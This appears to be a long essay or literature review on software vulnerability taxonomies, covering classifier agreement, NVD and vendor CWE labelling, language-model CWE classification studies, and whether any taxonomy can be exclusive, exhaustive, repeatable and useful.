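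In *On Privacy Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* (2021), two coders matched 41 privacy-related weakness types from the CWE, MITRE's catalogue, to a set of privacy threats. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.874 for the weakness types and 0.875 for individual reported flaws.

The highest agreement value comes from an easier task. For *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), one author and a doctoral student checked C programs for each weakness on a list, with a kappa of 0.962. They only had to decide whether each weakness was present, so they never had to choose a single label for a program with two weaknesses.

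But people can also agree poorly on a yes/no question. In *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026), two authors with software security experience read 361 comments in which programmers admitted to shortcuts or unfinished work, and judged whether each comment could indicate a security flaw. Their kappa was only 0.34. Comments often give little information about what the code does, and people may disagree about what counts as a flaw before they try to classify it.

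Some disagreements arise because a flaw belongs to two types. For *Automated Mapping of CVE Vulnerability Records to MITRE CWE Weaknesses* (2023), annotators labeled 4,012 flaws by hand using 25 weakness types, in two rounds plus a third for conflicts. They gave 407 of them more than one label because one weakness caused another, as when cross-site scripting leads to code injection. If the annotators had been allowed only one label per flaw, they could reasonably have disagreed on about a tenth of the flaws.

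A better test would use more people, none of whom helped design the categories, and would ask some of them to repeat the task later. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) comes close, with 196 raters, 59 of whom rated flaws again later. However, the raters assessed the severity of the flaws, not their type.

### The national database and the vendors

Much larger samples exist because several organizations label the same flaws in the course of their work. Software vendors and other authorized organizations publish records of flaws and can assign each one a CWE type. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may then assign their own type. A second NVD analyst reviews the first one's work, but the review is not an independent judgment because the reviewer has already seen the first analyst's choice.

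NVD scores the organizations on how often the types they give their 40 most recent flaws match its own. An organization needs at least 70 percent to reach the second of three levels and 95 percent for the highest. In NVD's *CWE Statistics for CERT/CC as of 08/28/2020* (2020), the CERT Coordination Center matched on 29 of 44 types (some flaws had more than one), or 65.9 percent. In *CWE Statistics for CERT/CC as of 05/08/2021* (2021), it matched on 21 of 44, or 47.7 percent. The two samples are small and share some flaws, so the drop may not mean much.

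These percentages would be even lower if NVD counted only identical labels. NVD uses a subset of the CWE that leaves out many specific types, and it accepts a more specific label from a vendor as a match. If a vendor reported the fingerd flaw today as a stack-based buffer overflow and NVD called it an out-of-bounds write, NVD would count this as agreement. NVD does not accept labels that are too broad. When CERT called one flaw improper authentication, NVD recorded a mismatch because a more specific type was available.

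According to *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024), NVD and the software company Red Hat assign different types to 44.3 percent of the flaws that both classify. For example, NVD labels a 2023 flaw in the download tool curl an out-of-bounds write, while Red Hat gives it a broader type that covers memory buffer errors in general. Both labels are true and differ only in how specific they are.

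Researchers will have fewer chances to make such comparisons because, in April 2026, NVD stopped routinely labeling every flaw and began concentrating on those that attackers are known to exploit or that affect software important to the US government.

### Language models as classifiers

Researchers have also compared NVD's labels with those of language models, which can classify far more flaws than a person could. Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the descriptions of 244,866 flaws and choose among 205 types. It chose the same type as NVD for 73.1 percent of them. The figure rises to 84.5 percent if choosing the immediate parent or child of NVD's type in the CWE hierarchy also counts as a match, so more than two-fifths of the disagreements were about how specific the label should be.

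Mosievskiy then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged Sonnet's label clearly more accurate in 72 cases and NVD's in three. The rest were ambiguous or had two acceptable labels. These results warrant some caution because Mosievskiy was the only reviewer, is not a CWE specialist, and had read Sonnet's reasoning for its labels.

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, used more evidence for each flaw. Their system, CWEAgent, combines several language models. It reads the description, security advisories, the repair and the code, and chooses among 842 types. A separate model then judges every case in which CWEAgent and NVD disagree. They applied it to 15,556 flaws in open-source software, with these results:

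| Outcome | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| Identical labels | 49.70% |
| Different labels that overlap, both defensible | 25.01% |
| NVD's label defensible from another perspective | 6.36% |
| NVD's label contradicts or lacks support in the evidence | 3.63% |
| NVD's label right, CWEAgent's wrong | 15.30% |

Chance explains little of the agreement. If both sides used each type as often as NVD does in this sample, they would agree by chance on roughly 4 percent of the flaws.

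The exact match rate is much lower than Mosievskiy's 73.1 percent, partly because the two studies set different tasks. Sonnet worked only from the descriptions, whose wording probably also influenced many of NVD's labels. CWEAgent had just over four times as many types to choose from, but could not use those that MITRE discourages or prohibits for labeling individual flaws. NVD's labels include such types for over 16 percent of the sample, so CWEAgent could not match those labels exactly.

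Agreement also depends heavily on the type of flaw. The labels were identical in 89 percent of cases for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page that other people open, but in only 18 percent for the group of authorization errors. Nong and colleagues also found that agreement varied with the organization that first published the flaw, from 39 percent for Red Hat to 84 percent for Wordfence among those in their table. They treat the organization as a sign of how reliable a label is, but Wordfence's high figure may partly reflect the flaws it handles. It specializes in the web publishing system WordPress, where easily labeled flaws such as cross-site scripting are common.

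The model used to assess the disagreements was right in 90 of 100 test cases, so the shares in the table are estimates. Two authors separately reviewed the 564 labels that the model flagged as inconsistent with the evidence, and confirmed 434 errors. Their agreement was good (kappa = 0.87), but they were judging whether a given label was wrong, which is easier than choosing one from 842.

The most common confirmed error, at 23 percent, was labeling a consequence instead of its cause. In one case, a program could use the same random value twice with one encryption key, which let an attacker recover secret key material. NVD labeled the flaw as exposure of sensitive information. MITRE instructs analysts to label the root cause, which in this case was the reused value. Without that instruction, both labels would be correct, and analysts would have no rule for choosing between them.

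Models and people do not always differ in the same direction. Sonnet often chose a more specific type than NVD, but in *FORGE* (2025), a study of smart contracts, human experts tended to choose more specific types than the language model did. Overall agreement was still high, at 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but can treat some disagreements as more serious than others.

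### Agreement without correctness

High agreement shows that classifiers behave alike, but they may all be following the same arbitrary convention. For example, if two teams asked the questions in Aslam's decision tree in different orders, everyone on a team could choose the same category for the xterm flaw, but a different one from the other team's.

The smart contract experts may have developed a convention of this kind when their kappa rose from 0.60 to above 0.90. They may have made the definitions clearer or learned how the other person usually decided doubtful cases. Finding out would require giving the written definitions to a third expert who had not taken part.

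NVD's scoring system also encourages vendors to label flaws as NVD does. A vendor whose labels don't match NVD's can change them, and NVD raises the vendor's level if the new labels match better. The resulting labels are easier to combine, which is what Howard and Longstaff wanted from a common language. But if the vendor's original label was right and NVD's was wrong, the vendor improves its score by copying the mistake.

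A language model can learn such habits from examples. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, tested a small model on 2,000 flaws from 2024. Before fine-tuning, its output matched NVD's type for 25.7 percent of them. After fine-tuning on NVD's labels from 2022 and 2023, it matched for 68.8 percent of the same flaws and 70.9 percent of a full set of 36,325.

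Some of this improvement may be real, since the untrained model may have had poor recall of the CWE's types and their numbers. But a much simpler program, trained only on the words in each description, matched NVD on 66.2 percent of the sample. Many descriptions name the weakness, so a program can find the usual label without analyzing how the flaw works. Nong and colleagues avoided training CWEAgent on NVD's labels for this reason. A model trained on those labels would reproduce NVD's mistakes, and its agreement with NVD would then look like evidence that the labels were right.

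Conventions can also differ between organizations. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) found that a model trained to predict one organization's severity ratings could lose 40 percent of its accuracy on another's. They warn that such a model may be learning an organization's attitude to risk instead of the severity of the flaws. The same could happen with weakness types, though their figures do not measure it.

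Copies of a single model can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Nong and colleagues set GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to give the same answer whenever the input was the same, and asked it to classify 100 flaws. Two of the researchers had agreed that NVD's label for each flaw was clearly right. The model chose that label for 46 flaws. Another 13 of its answers were defensible, and the remaining 41 were not. Ten copies of this model would agree on every flaw, with a kappa of 1, and would all get the same 41 wrong.

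Agreement between organizations is better evidence if they reach their answers independently. The CWE-CVE Benchmark, a proposed collection of flaws for testing classifiers, is meant to include a score for how far organizations agree on each flaw's type. The score would be high if Red Hat, Microsoft and IBM all chose the same type, even if two of them had copied the third, so the benchmark would also need to record where each label came from.

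People can check some flaws' labels against the facts. NVD labeled a 2022 flaw in the text editor Vim an out-of-bounds write, but a memory-monitoring tool had reported that the program read past the end of its buffer, and the repair stopped it from doing so. The correct type was therefore an out-of-bounds read, no matter how many people might have agreed on "write". No such check can settle whether the xterm flaw is an access validation error or a race condition, so a rule that picks one can make the answers repeatable without making them more correct.

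## Whether any taxonomy could meet all the criteria

Bishop and Bailey found overlapping categories in three schemes. Krsul examined many more and concluded that existing schemes are ambiguous and do little to explain or predict flaws. These repeated failures might mean that no taxonomy can meet the criteria, or that people kept making avoidable mistakes.

### Krsul's seventeen schemes

Krsul's survey lists seventeen schemes and finds fault with fifteen. Of the other two, Krsul set aside a 1975 scheme by Endres because its categories depend on a particular application and machine. The survey describes the other, Dodson's extension of Aslam's scheme for use with a testing tool, without criticizing it. One of the fifteen, by Basili and Perricone, separates errors in data from errors in control (the path a program takes). If a programmer changes the wrong element of a table and this makes the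 program take a wrong path, the mistake belongs in both categories.

| Krsul's main objection | Schemes |
|---|---|
| One case fits several categories | Aslam; Ostrand and Weyuker; Basili and Perricone; impact; threat (Parker); Perry and Wallich; Howard |
| The classifier can't find out the answer | Knuth; origin and causes (Longstaff); ease of exploitation (Longstaff) |
| Key terms have no agreed meaning | access required (Longstaff); affected component; complexity of exploitation |
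| The category depends on the choice of repair | DeMillo and Mathur |
| The list mixes unlike things | Cohen |
| None: set aside as inapplicable | Endres |
| None: only described | Dodson |

Krsul separately criticized two schemes outside this list, those of Landwehr and colleagues and of Matt Bishop.

This is weaker evidence against taxonomies of security flaws than it appears, because only eight of the seventeen schemes sort security flaws. Five sort programming errors in general, and four sort attacks or hostile acts. Krsul also mainly tested whether people can observe the features and whether the answers are unique, and said little about exhaustiveness.

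Many of the taxonomies' problems look fixable. For example, "system utility" means different things on different operating systems, which makes the affected component hard to name, but a definition for each system would largely solve this. Krsul blamed most of the limitations on conflicting definitions of a flaw or fault. He evidently thought better taxonomies were possible, since an appendix to his thesis offers improved versions of several schemes.

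Krsul's own taxonomy sorts flaws by the assumptions that programmers make about a program's environment, first by the object an assumption concerns and then by the attribute of that object. Bazaz and Arthur consider it one of the best taxonomies up to their time, but object that people can disagree about what is an object and what is an attribute. For example, an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program, could be an attribute of the running program or an object in its own right.

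Bazaz and Arthur claim to have avoided such ambiguity. They classify the constraints and assumptions that attackers violate, and argue that each belongs to only one resource: memory, input/output or cryptography. But one of their constraints is that input/output routines must not treat a user's data as a format string, a set of instructions for laying out text. They list it under memory, although it also concerns input/output. Even if each constraint belonged to only one resource, a single flaw could violate several constraints.

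### Later reviews

MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, the CWE, has come closest to a perfect score, at least nominally. *A Comparison of the CWE Development and Research Views* (Christey, 2008), a MITRE draft, scored two arrangements of the catalogue, one for developers and one for researchers, along with an earlier taxonomy, Seven Pernicious Kingdoms. The table covers five of Howard's six criteria because Christey did not score usefulness.

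| Criterion | Seven Pernicious Kingdoms | Development view | Research view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | no | no | yes |
| Exhaustive | no | yes | yes |
| Unambiguous | no | no | yes |
| Repeatable | no | no | yes |
| Accepted | yes | yes | no |

The Research view gets a yes on all four core criteria, but Christey's text shows that some of these scores describe goals, so they don't establish the view as a counterexample to the claim that no taxonomy has met the criteria. Christey writes that exclusivity "has been difficult to accomplish" and that further work is needed. Entries in the Research view had 1.2 parent categories on average, slightly more than the 1.1 in the Development view, which got a no for exclusivity. The evidence for repeatability was that pairs of CWE team members had often classified issues the same way, but Christey adds that differences of perspective could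 still lead to ambiguous results.

*Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* (2024) also evaluates its own taxonomy. It reports that the categories do not overlap, though some depend on each other. It calls the taxonomy complete for the objects its authors identified, but acknowledges that they may have missed some. As for replicability, the authors arrived at the same classes when they applied their method to new areas, but this does not show that other people would.

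Reviews of other people's taxonomies are less favorable. *OpenSCV* (Vidal, Ivaki and Laranjeiro, 2023) reviewed more than a dozen schemes for flaws in smart contracts and found unclear names, missing flaws and overlaps. One scheme lists "access control breached" under denial of service, although access control is a category of its own. Vidal and colleagues want the categories at each level to be equally abstract and to share a perspective, but they admit that this is difficult and that some sets of flaws are too varied for it.

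In *A taxonomy of cyber risk taxonomies*, Rabitti, Khorrami Chokami and colleagues (2024) asked whether schemes used by insurers, governments and researchers were complete, exclusive, clear and divisible into finer classes. They judged the FBI's list of Internet crimes complete but possibly not exclusive, and a scheme for financial firms clear but possibly not complete. In another scheme, a phishing attack in which an employee clicks on a link falls under both "external event" and "action of people". These schemes classify risks, so the findings apply to flaw taxonomies only by analogy.

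A survey in Launius's *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* (2020) shows how unreliable opinions can be, even about coverage. Launius asked 84 people, most of them at one financial company, to rate four threat taxonomies. Overall, they rated the Open Threat Taxonomy the most complete, although Launius had found no place in it for legal threats. They put a taxonomy from Carnegie Mellon third, although Launius had found no event it left out. They did not rate exclusivity, but Launius judged that ENISA's categories overlap, because eavesdropping also fits ENISA's definition of nefarious activity.

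None of these reviews identifies a taxonomy that independent testers found to meet all the criteria. Gregio, Barbato and colleagues surveyed proposals for classifying flaws and reported that none was generally accepted. According to *Java Components Vulnerabilities* (2007), the CVE project, which assigns identifying numbers to publicly known flaws, had given up using taxonomies.

### Sorting flaws by serial number

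Those numbers would themselves make a taxonomy that meets the four core criteria. Suppose that we sort flaws by the last digit of their CVE number. If n(f) is the number of flaw f, there are ten categories:

C_d = {f : the last digit of n(f) is d}, for d = 0, 1, …, 9.

Sorting flaws by the last digit of their CVE number puts Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) in category 0. The encryption flaw with the repeated random value (CVE-2026-26014), which Nong and colleagues found mislabeled, goes in category 4. Like sorting by the first letter of a program's name, this scheme gives each flaw exactly one category, and everyone will assign the same one. It also covers future flaws of kinds that nobody has imagined, provided they get a number. The only difficulty is that a flaw may accidentally receive two numbers, so somebody has to decide which one to keep.

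The scheme is useless for understanding flaws because the last digit has nothing to do with how they work. Let R be any property of interest, such as "the programmer repaired it by adding a check". A category is informative about R only if R is more or less common in it than among flaws in general. For last digits, we should expect

P(R | C_d) ≈ P(R) for every d.

If 30 percent of all flaws have the property, about 30 percent of the flaws in each category will have it too. The scheme could still help a manager divide work evenly among ten analysts, but it does not provide the insight that Howard and Longstaff wanted or the explanations and predictions that Krsul wanted.

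The four core criteria are therefore compatible with each other, and any proof that no taxonomy can meet all the criteria would have to involve usefulness. Usefulness is also harder to define precisely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a method by Nickerson and colleagues for deciding when a taxonomy is finished. Anyone can check one of its conditions, that no characteristic appears twice within a dimension, but the conditions for usefulness, such as being concise and explanatory, are explicitly subjective.

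Real projects face a milder version of this trade-off. *Software Vulnerability Taxonomy Consolidation* combined flaw data from several sources, using only what a simple program could extract without ambiguity. It describes the results as repeatable, unambiguous and exhaustive, but acknowledges that they lack much of the data that administrators, developers and researchers would find useful, partly because the sources recorded it as free-form text.

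### The argument from several necessary conditions

No single author gives a full argument that useful categories must overlap, but one can reconstruct it from points in this literature:

1. Useful categories group flaws by their cause or remedy.
2. A flaw usually needs several conditions at once.
3. Nothing in the flaw itself ranks those conditions.
4. So placing a flaw in a single category depends on a convention.

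The xterm flaw shows how this works. It depends on three conditions:

- **Privilege:** xterm opens the log file with root's rights.
- **Gap:** xterm checks the file name and opens the file in two separate steps.
- **Substitution:** the user can make the name refer to another file between those steps.

Removing any one of these conditions eliminates the flaw. Without root's rights, Unix would stop xterm from opening the password file. Without the gap between the check and the opening, xterm would open the same file it had checked. If the user could not substitute another file, the name would still refer to the harmless log. A taxonomy might reasonably have categories for excessive privileges, race conditions and unsafe file names, and the xterm flaw would belong in all three. Sorting by remedy does not resolve this overlap, because each condition suggests a different repair.

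More generally, let N(f) be the set of conditions that flaw f needs, and let category Cᵢ contain every flaw that needs condition i. If N(f) contains both i and j, then f belongs to both Cᵢ and Cⱼ. To make the categories exclusive, we need a rule r that picks one condition from each set:

Cᵢ = {f : r(N(f)) = i}.

Aslam's fixed order of questions is one such rule. According to the argument, every such rule comes from the people classifying the flaws, because all of a flaw's conditions are equally necessary.

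The xterm flaw is not unusual in this respect. In a comment on the blog post *Do Kings Play Chess on Folding Glass Stools?*, a reader who had worked on the CWE argues that most flaws are not "atomic". The reader's first example is flaws involving links to files, which can combine predictable names, race conditions, permissions and operations that take two steps instead of one. The post itself says that a taxonomy must be exclusive, and points out that nobody can be both a person and a penguin, but someone can easily use both a Mac and Windows. On the commenter's view, most flaws can likewise belong to more than one category.

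### Categories that ignore causes and remedies

Categories can be useful without grouping flaws by cause or remedy. Landwehr and colleagues sorted flaws by location, among other things, to help people decide where to look for more. A company could also sort its repaired flaws by the team that closed each report. If its records allow only one closing team per report, these categories are exclusive, and they are exhaustive for the closed reports. Anyone can look up which team closed a report. This taxonomy therefore meets the four core criteria, and the counts would help the company decide which teams need more staff or training.

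Its use is limited, however, because the categories would mean nothing at another company and a programmer could not learn from them what mistake to avoid. They are also mutually exclusive only because the company's records list one team per repair, even when two teams worked on it.

Killourhy, Maxion and Tan, in *A defense-centric taxonomy based on attack manifestations*, group attacks by how they appear to a defender. This is useful to people who design monitoring programs, even if two attacks that look the same exploit quite different flaws.

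But a taxonomy that ignores causes can still have overlapping categories. Rabitti and colleagues describe harm-based schemes, which many insurers use because they need to estimate losses. The insurer AXA, for example, separates financial, reputational and legal harm. A company with a damaged reputation can also lose customers and money, so one incident can easily involve two kinds of harm. A flaw's location is not always unique either, since people can disagree about whether the xterm flaw is in xterm or in Unix.

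The premise is more plausible for a taxonomy meant to help people prevent flaws or search for similar ones, because its categories need to convey something about how the flaws arise or how to remove them.

### Flaws with only one condition

Some flaws seem to have only one condition that matters. In an example from Landwehr and colleagues, a programmer makes a cash machine accept 9999 as the PIN for any card. The machine also needs electricity and banknotes before anyone can exploit the flaw, but nobody would classify the flaw under either. The second premise should therefore count only conditions that someone could sensibly change to repair the flaw, and here the obvious one is the extra code.

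The number of conditions also depends on what we count as the flaw. If the fingerd flaw is that a request can overwrite memory outside its allotted space, the missing length check is enough to explain it, and the flaw has one natural category. If the flaw is that an outsider can run instructions on the machine, the explanation also has to include that the request can overwrite the return address and that the machine will execute data, so the flaw has several natural categories.

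It is unclear how often a flaw depends on several conditions. Annotators gave more than one label to about a tenth of the 4,012 flaws in the hand-labeled collection, which suggests that a single label is often enough in practice. But they had only 25 types to choose from, and a flaw may depend on a condition that has no label. The xterm flaw, for example, would get only one label from a list that included race conditions but not excessive privileges.

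### Ranking the conditions

The third premise is the most important, because a good way to rank conditions would give even complicated flaws a single category. One could rank them by who can fix the flaw. xterm's programmers could change xterm fairly quickly, while a change to the way Unix opens files would have affected many other programs. That is a practical reason to classify the xterm flaw under something xterm does.

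It still leaves two candidates, since xterm's programmers could have removed either the privilege or the gap. The ranking also depends on who is classifying. An administrator who cannot rewrite xterm can take away its privileges, while a designer of a new operating system can provide a single operation that both checks and opens a file. Each has a good reason to choose a different condition. The choice is not arbitrary, because it depends on what each person can change, but it can't be made from the flaw alone.

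Another approach is to classify a flaw by the first departure from the specification, the description of what each part should do. This works well for fingerd. The gets routine behaved as documented, and the machine returned to the address it found, as designed. The first mistake was accepting a request of any length into a 512-byte buffer, so the flaw belongs under missing length checks. The Bugs Framework likewise traces a flaw back to an initial bug or fault.

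This rule needs a detailed, correct specification. xterm's checking and opening calls both behaved as documented. If xterm's specification required only a check of the user's rights before opening the log, xterm followed it. If it prohibited xterm from ever writing to a file that the user could not write to, the departure came when xterm opened the password file. Even then, the specification does not determine whether the flaw was xterm's privilege or the gap between the two calls. The rule fails completely for the TENEX password flaw, because both components could each be correct and still leak the password together. It also fails when the specification is itself the mistake, as with TCP's limited space for unfinished connections.

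Without a specification, people may disagree about how far back to trace a flaw. The commenter on the blog post points out that by the time a number grows too large for its allotted space, someone has already made an earlier mistake. In Christey's Research view, the use of an empty pointer, which leads to no valid object, always counts as the result of some other error, such as a forgotten check. Christey admits that this ignores the odd case where a programmer supplies the empty pointer on purpose. The rule is sensible, but it is a decision about how to describe such flaws.

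MITRE's instruction to label the root cause with the most specific type available is a ranking rule too, and it has not removed the overlaps. For about 31 percent of the flaws that Nong and colleagues examined, NVD's label differed from their own system's but was still defensible. A few extra rules probably would not correct the real errors either. The 434 labels they confirmed as wrong involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and nearly 95 percent of these pairs occurred only once.

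### How far the argument reaches

The argument works best for taxonomies that sort flaws by cause or remedy and have separate categories for conditions that often occur together. If such a taxonomy has no rule for choosing among the conditions, some flaws, such as the xterm flaw, will fit several categories.

A taxonomy can avoid this by adopting a convention, which the four core criteria allow. If everyone agrees to classify flaws like xterm's as race conditions, and the written definitions include this rule, the categories can be exclusive and the answers repeatable. That convention may be the best one for a particular purpose, but people with other purposes may want a different one, which makes it hard for everyone to accept a single taxonomy. Rabitti and colleagues accept this and hold that a taxonomy can suit its purpose without having every desirable property.

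The argument does not prove that every useful taxonomy must fail. The company's list of closing teams already meets the core criteria for a modest purpose, and a more ambitious taxonomy might meet them by using a feature nobody has thought of yet, a possibility the blog commenter leaves open. The history of the periodic table is somewhat encouraging. Mendeleev arranged the elements mainly by weight but had to put tellurium before iodine, although tellurium is heavier. Decades later, scientists found that nuclear charge gives the right order without exception.

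## Taxonomies that allow several labels for one flaw

In *Vulnerabilities Analysis* (1999), a paper for a symposium on intrusion detection, Matt Bishop proposed a classification that deliberately lets one flaw fall into several categories. Three years earlier, he had criticized RISOS, Protection Analysis and Aslam for allowing this. A working group of ISO, the international standards body, later circulated the 1999 paper as document N0440.

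### Bishop's later criteria

Bishop lists five properties that a classification of flaws should have:

- Similar flaws go in the same class. All race conditions belong together, for instance, though some of them may also belong with flaws that involve dangerous file permissions.
- Each class has exactly one property, so a classifier only has to answer yes or no. "Is it a coding fault or an environment fault?" becomes two questions.
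- Every term has a clear definition. Bishop rejects even "coding fault", because one can argue that a program should have checked for a badly configured environment.
- The classes depend on technical details, such as the code or the environment, and not on whether someone meant to cause harm.
- A flaw may belong to several classes.

Bishop included the last property because one can rarely characterize a flaw in exactly one way. By 1999 the emphasis had also shifted to finding flaws before attackers do. Bishop and Bailey's first goal had been a historical record, which is tidier if each flaw has one place. But someone searching for race conditions wants to see all of them, including those that also depend on permissions.

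Bishop still criticizes the three older schemes for failing to give each flaw a unique place, although the new criteria no longer require one. Part of the criticism still holds. Bishop now wants several labels that are all true of the flaw at once, but in the older schemes the category changes with the point of view, and two people may answer the same question differently.

### Independent axes and yes/no features

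A taxonomy can give a flaw several labels by classifying it along separate axes, as Landwehr and colleagues did with genesis, time and location. Bishop's *A Taxonomy of UNIX System and Network Vulnerabilities* (1995) uses six axes: the nature of the flaw, when it entered the system, where someone exploits it, what it affects, how many components an attack needs, and who or what identified it.

A taxonomy can use separate axes for different questions about a flaw, but each axis still allows only one answer. Bishop reused the Protection Analysis categories for the axis that describes the nature of the flaw, and the xterm flaw could go in five places within them. "Race condition" and "permission error" would both be answers on this axis, so a classifier would have to choose between them.

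Yes/no features remove that choice, because no answer rules out another. Besides the questions about threats, Krsul defined 22 features for mistaken assumptions that programmers make about a program's environment. One assumption is that a file name stays bound to a particular object, which is clearly the mistake in xterm. Another is that certain directories have certain permissions, which arguably applies to xterm too. Fingerd gets a yes for the assumption that data from the network are always valid and within bounds.

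Krsul chose these features so that a flaw would disappear if the assumption were true. Each yes answer therefore identifies something the flaw depends on. Bishop, who sat on Krsul's examining committee, based the 1999 classification on this idea.

### Listing the conditions a flaw needs

Bishop describes a flaw by the set of conditions that must hold for it to exist. Bishop lists two for the xterm flaw: time passes between checking the file name and opening the file, and an attacker can change which file the name refers to. The first condition groups the flaw with race conditions. The second groups it with permission problems, because it depends on who may write to the directory that contains the file.

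The table compares the xterm flaw with the mkdir and fingerd flaws and an invented one. In the invented case, root regularly runs a script from a directory that any user can write to, so an attacker can replace the script.

| Condition | xterm | mkdir | Replaceable script | fingerd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program uses a file name in two separate steps | yes | yes | no | no |
| An attacker can change what the name refers to | yes | yes | yes | no |
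| The program does not check the length of its input | no | no | no | yes |

A search for the first condition finds xterm and mkdir, and a search for the second finds both of them and the script. If a taxonomy had classified xterm only as a race condition, someone looking for permission problems would have missed it. Bishop points out that a program can easily test for the second condition by scanning permissions across the whole file system.

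The permissions in the xterm case are correct, however. The attacker swaps a file in his or her own directory, which users are supposed to be able to do. Labeling the flaw a "permission error" would be misleading, but a taxonomy can accurately list the permissions among the conditions the flaw needs.

Bishop's analysis identifies four conditions for the fingerd flaw: the program does not check the length of the request, it does not check that the request has the form of a user name or network address, the user can alter the return address, and the machine executes data as instructions. Each condition suggests a defense. For example, some vendors stopped their systems from executing data on the stack, though attackers could still use data elsewhere in memory.

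Bishop measures how closely two flaws are related by counting the conditions they share:

n = |C(a) ∩ C(b)|,

where C(a) and C(b) are the sets of conditions for flaws a and b. Bishop calls such flaws "n units apart", which is confusing because a larger n means that they are more alike. In the table, xterm and mkdir share two conditions and xterm and fingerd share none. A repair that removes a shared condition protects against both flaws, and possibly against others that nobody has found.

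### Whether the list of conditions is unique

Bishop allows a flaw to fit several categories, but hypothesizes that every flaw has exactly one smallest set of independent conditions, meaning that no condition in the set follows from the others. Bishop leaves this as an open question, and the paper's own examples cast doubt on it.

In the fingerd example, the correct form of a user name might include a maximum length. A program that doesn't check the length then also fails to check the form, so one condition follows from another. In the xterm example, Bishop treats root's privileges as background, so an analyst who counts them will list three conditions instead of two.

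MITRE's *CWE-61*, a current entry for programs that follow a link to the wrong file, lists four parts to the flaw: predictable names, a race condition, wrong permissions, and a name that does not lead to the correct object. MITRE calls such a combination a composite because removing any part eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. It also advises analysts to work out which parts are the real weaknesses in a given case, since a program may use predictable names on purpose.

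The number of shared conditions also depends on their wording. The table uses a broad version of Bishop's first condition. The original requires a program to perform a check and then open a file, but mkdir creates a directory and then changes its owner. Under the original wording, xterm and mkdir therefore share one condition instead of two.

Bishop hopes to handle such differences by nesting the conditions. For example, a program may start another program without resetting PATH, the list of directories where Unix looks for commands. This is one way of failing to make the new program's environment safe, which is one way of failing to properly limit what the new program can reach. A flaw that meets the first description also meets the other two, so moving up a level should broaden its label without contradicting the narrower one. Engle, Whalen and colleagues later organized conditions into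 a tree for this purpose in *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification* (2006).

Different points of view are harder to reconcile. Bishop suggests that each flaw may need three sets of conditions, one each for the flawed program, the attacker's program and the operating system, and says this needs more study.

Even a simple coding error can be described as any of several design flaws. In *informIT*, a message to a mailing list on secure programming, Christey (2009) considers a C routine that copies text without checking its length. The design flaw could be the choice of a language that permits this, the use of a risky function, a text format that does not store its own length, or the failure to validate input. Christey suggests that the answer may be "all of the above" and adds that this is where building a taxonomy gets really hard.

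### A taxonomy for developers

Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw wrote *Seven pernicious kingdoms* (2005) to teach programmers about common security mistakes. They call a broad group of errors a "kingdom" and a specific type of error a "phylum". Their seven kingdoms are input validation and representation, API abuse (misusing the functions that other software provides), security features, time and state, errors, code quality, and encapsulation. An eighth, environment, covers problems outside the source code.

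The number of kingdoms comes from a psychological finding that people can keep track of about seven things, which Tsipenyuk and colleagues treated as a hard limit. They included only errors that a program can find by examining source code, because they expected developers to learn from a tool that points out mistakes in their own work.

"Seven Pernicious Kingdoms" gives up on being exhaustive. It calls its list of phyla "certainly incomplete" and predicts that the list will change with programming languages and new attacks. It also puts simplicity ahead of making the kingdoms parallel, so they are not all defined on the same basis. "Time and state", for example, describes how errors arise, while "security features" names a subject area. The paper notes that earlier researchers had tried to match each flaw to exactly one category, but it does not promise to do this.

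The xterm and fingerd flaws each fit more than one kingdom. xterm has a file access race condition, which belongs to time and state, but it also keeps root's privileges when it should drop them, which belongs to security features. The fingerd flaw is a buffer overflow, which belongs to input validation, but it comes from calling `gets`, a dangerous function, and using such functions is a kind of API abuse. The overlap does little harm in teaching, since a programmer can learn from either entry.

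The paper criticizes older taxonomies for being inconsistent about whether a category describes the cause of a problem or its effect, but its own scheme also mixes the two. It names the phylum "buffer overflow" after the attack the flaw enables, and places it in a kingdom named after the missing validation that causes the flaw.

### A taxonomy for tool makers

Weber and colleagues, who were building tools to find flaws in code, answered Bishop and Bailey directly. They always classify a flaw from the point of view of the flawed system, and they count the operating system as part of that system. They therefore don't have to decide whether xterm or Unix is at fault, since the flaw belongs to the system the two form together.

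They agree that a flaw's category can depend on the level of abstraction, but deny that this has to be a problem. Their example is a component with a poorly specified interface, the set of rules by which other programs use it. The component's author and its user understand the rules differently, which results in a security flaw. One can blame either side, and find and repair the flaw in more than one place.

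Weber and colleagues decided that a flaw may have several categories if this results from the characteristics of the flaw itself. They could have kept the categories mutually exclusive by calling every such case a design error and excluding it from the taxonomy, but then they would have been unable to discuss a frequent source of security problems.

Some overlap between labels is useful, and some results from bad definitions. When two components are built on conflicting assumptions, the resulting flaw can deserve two labels because each may lead to a different repair. But adding the RISOS label "exploitable logic error" to a flaw gives a tool maker almost no information, because the label is so broad.

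Weber and colleagues also dropped a requirement that Krsul, and Bishop in his later work, both defended. They kept the distinction between deliberate and accidental flaws, even though an investigator may be unable to establish what a programmer intended. They argue that intention affects which tools will find a flaw. One tool they describe checks whether a program compares user-supplied numbers with a limit, but not whether the limit is correct. It has found many accidental flaws, but a programmer who wants to hide a flaw can defeat it by adding a meaningless comparison.

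### Counting flaws that have several labels

Suppose that a company has 100 flaws. Thirty are only race conditions, 30 are only permission errors, and 40 are both. If each flaw may have only one label, the result depends on what happens to the 40:

| Rule | Race conditions | Permission errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, with mixed cases counted as permission errors | 30% | 70% | 100% |
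| One label, with mixed cases divided equally | 50% | 50% | 100% |
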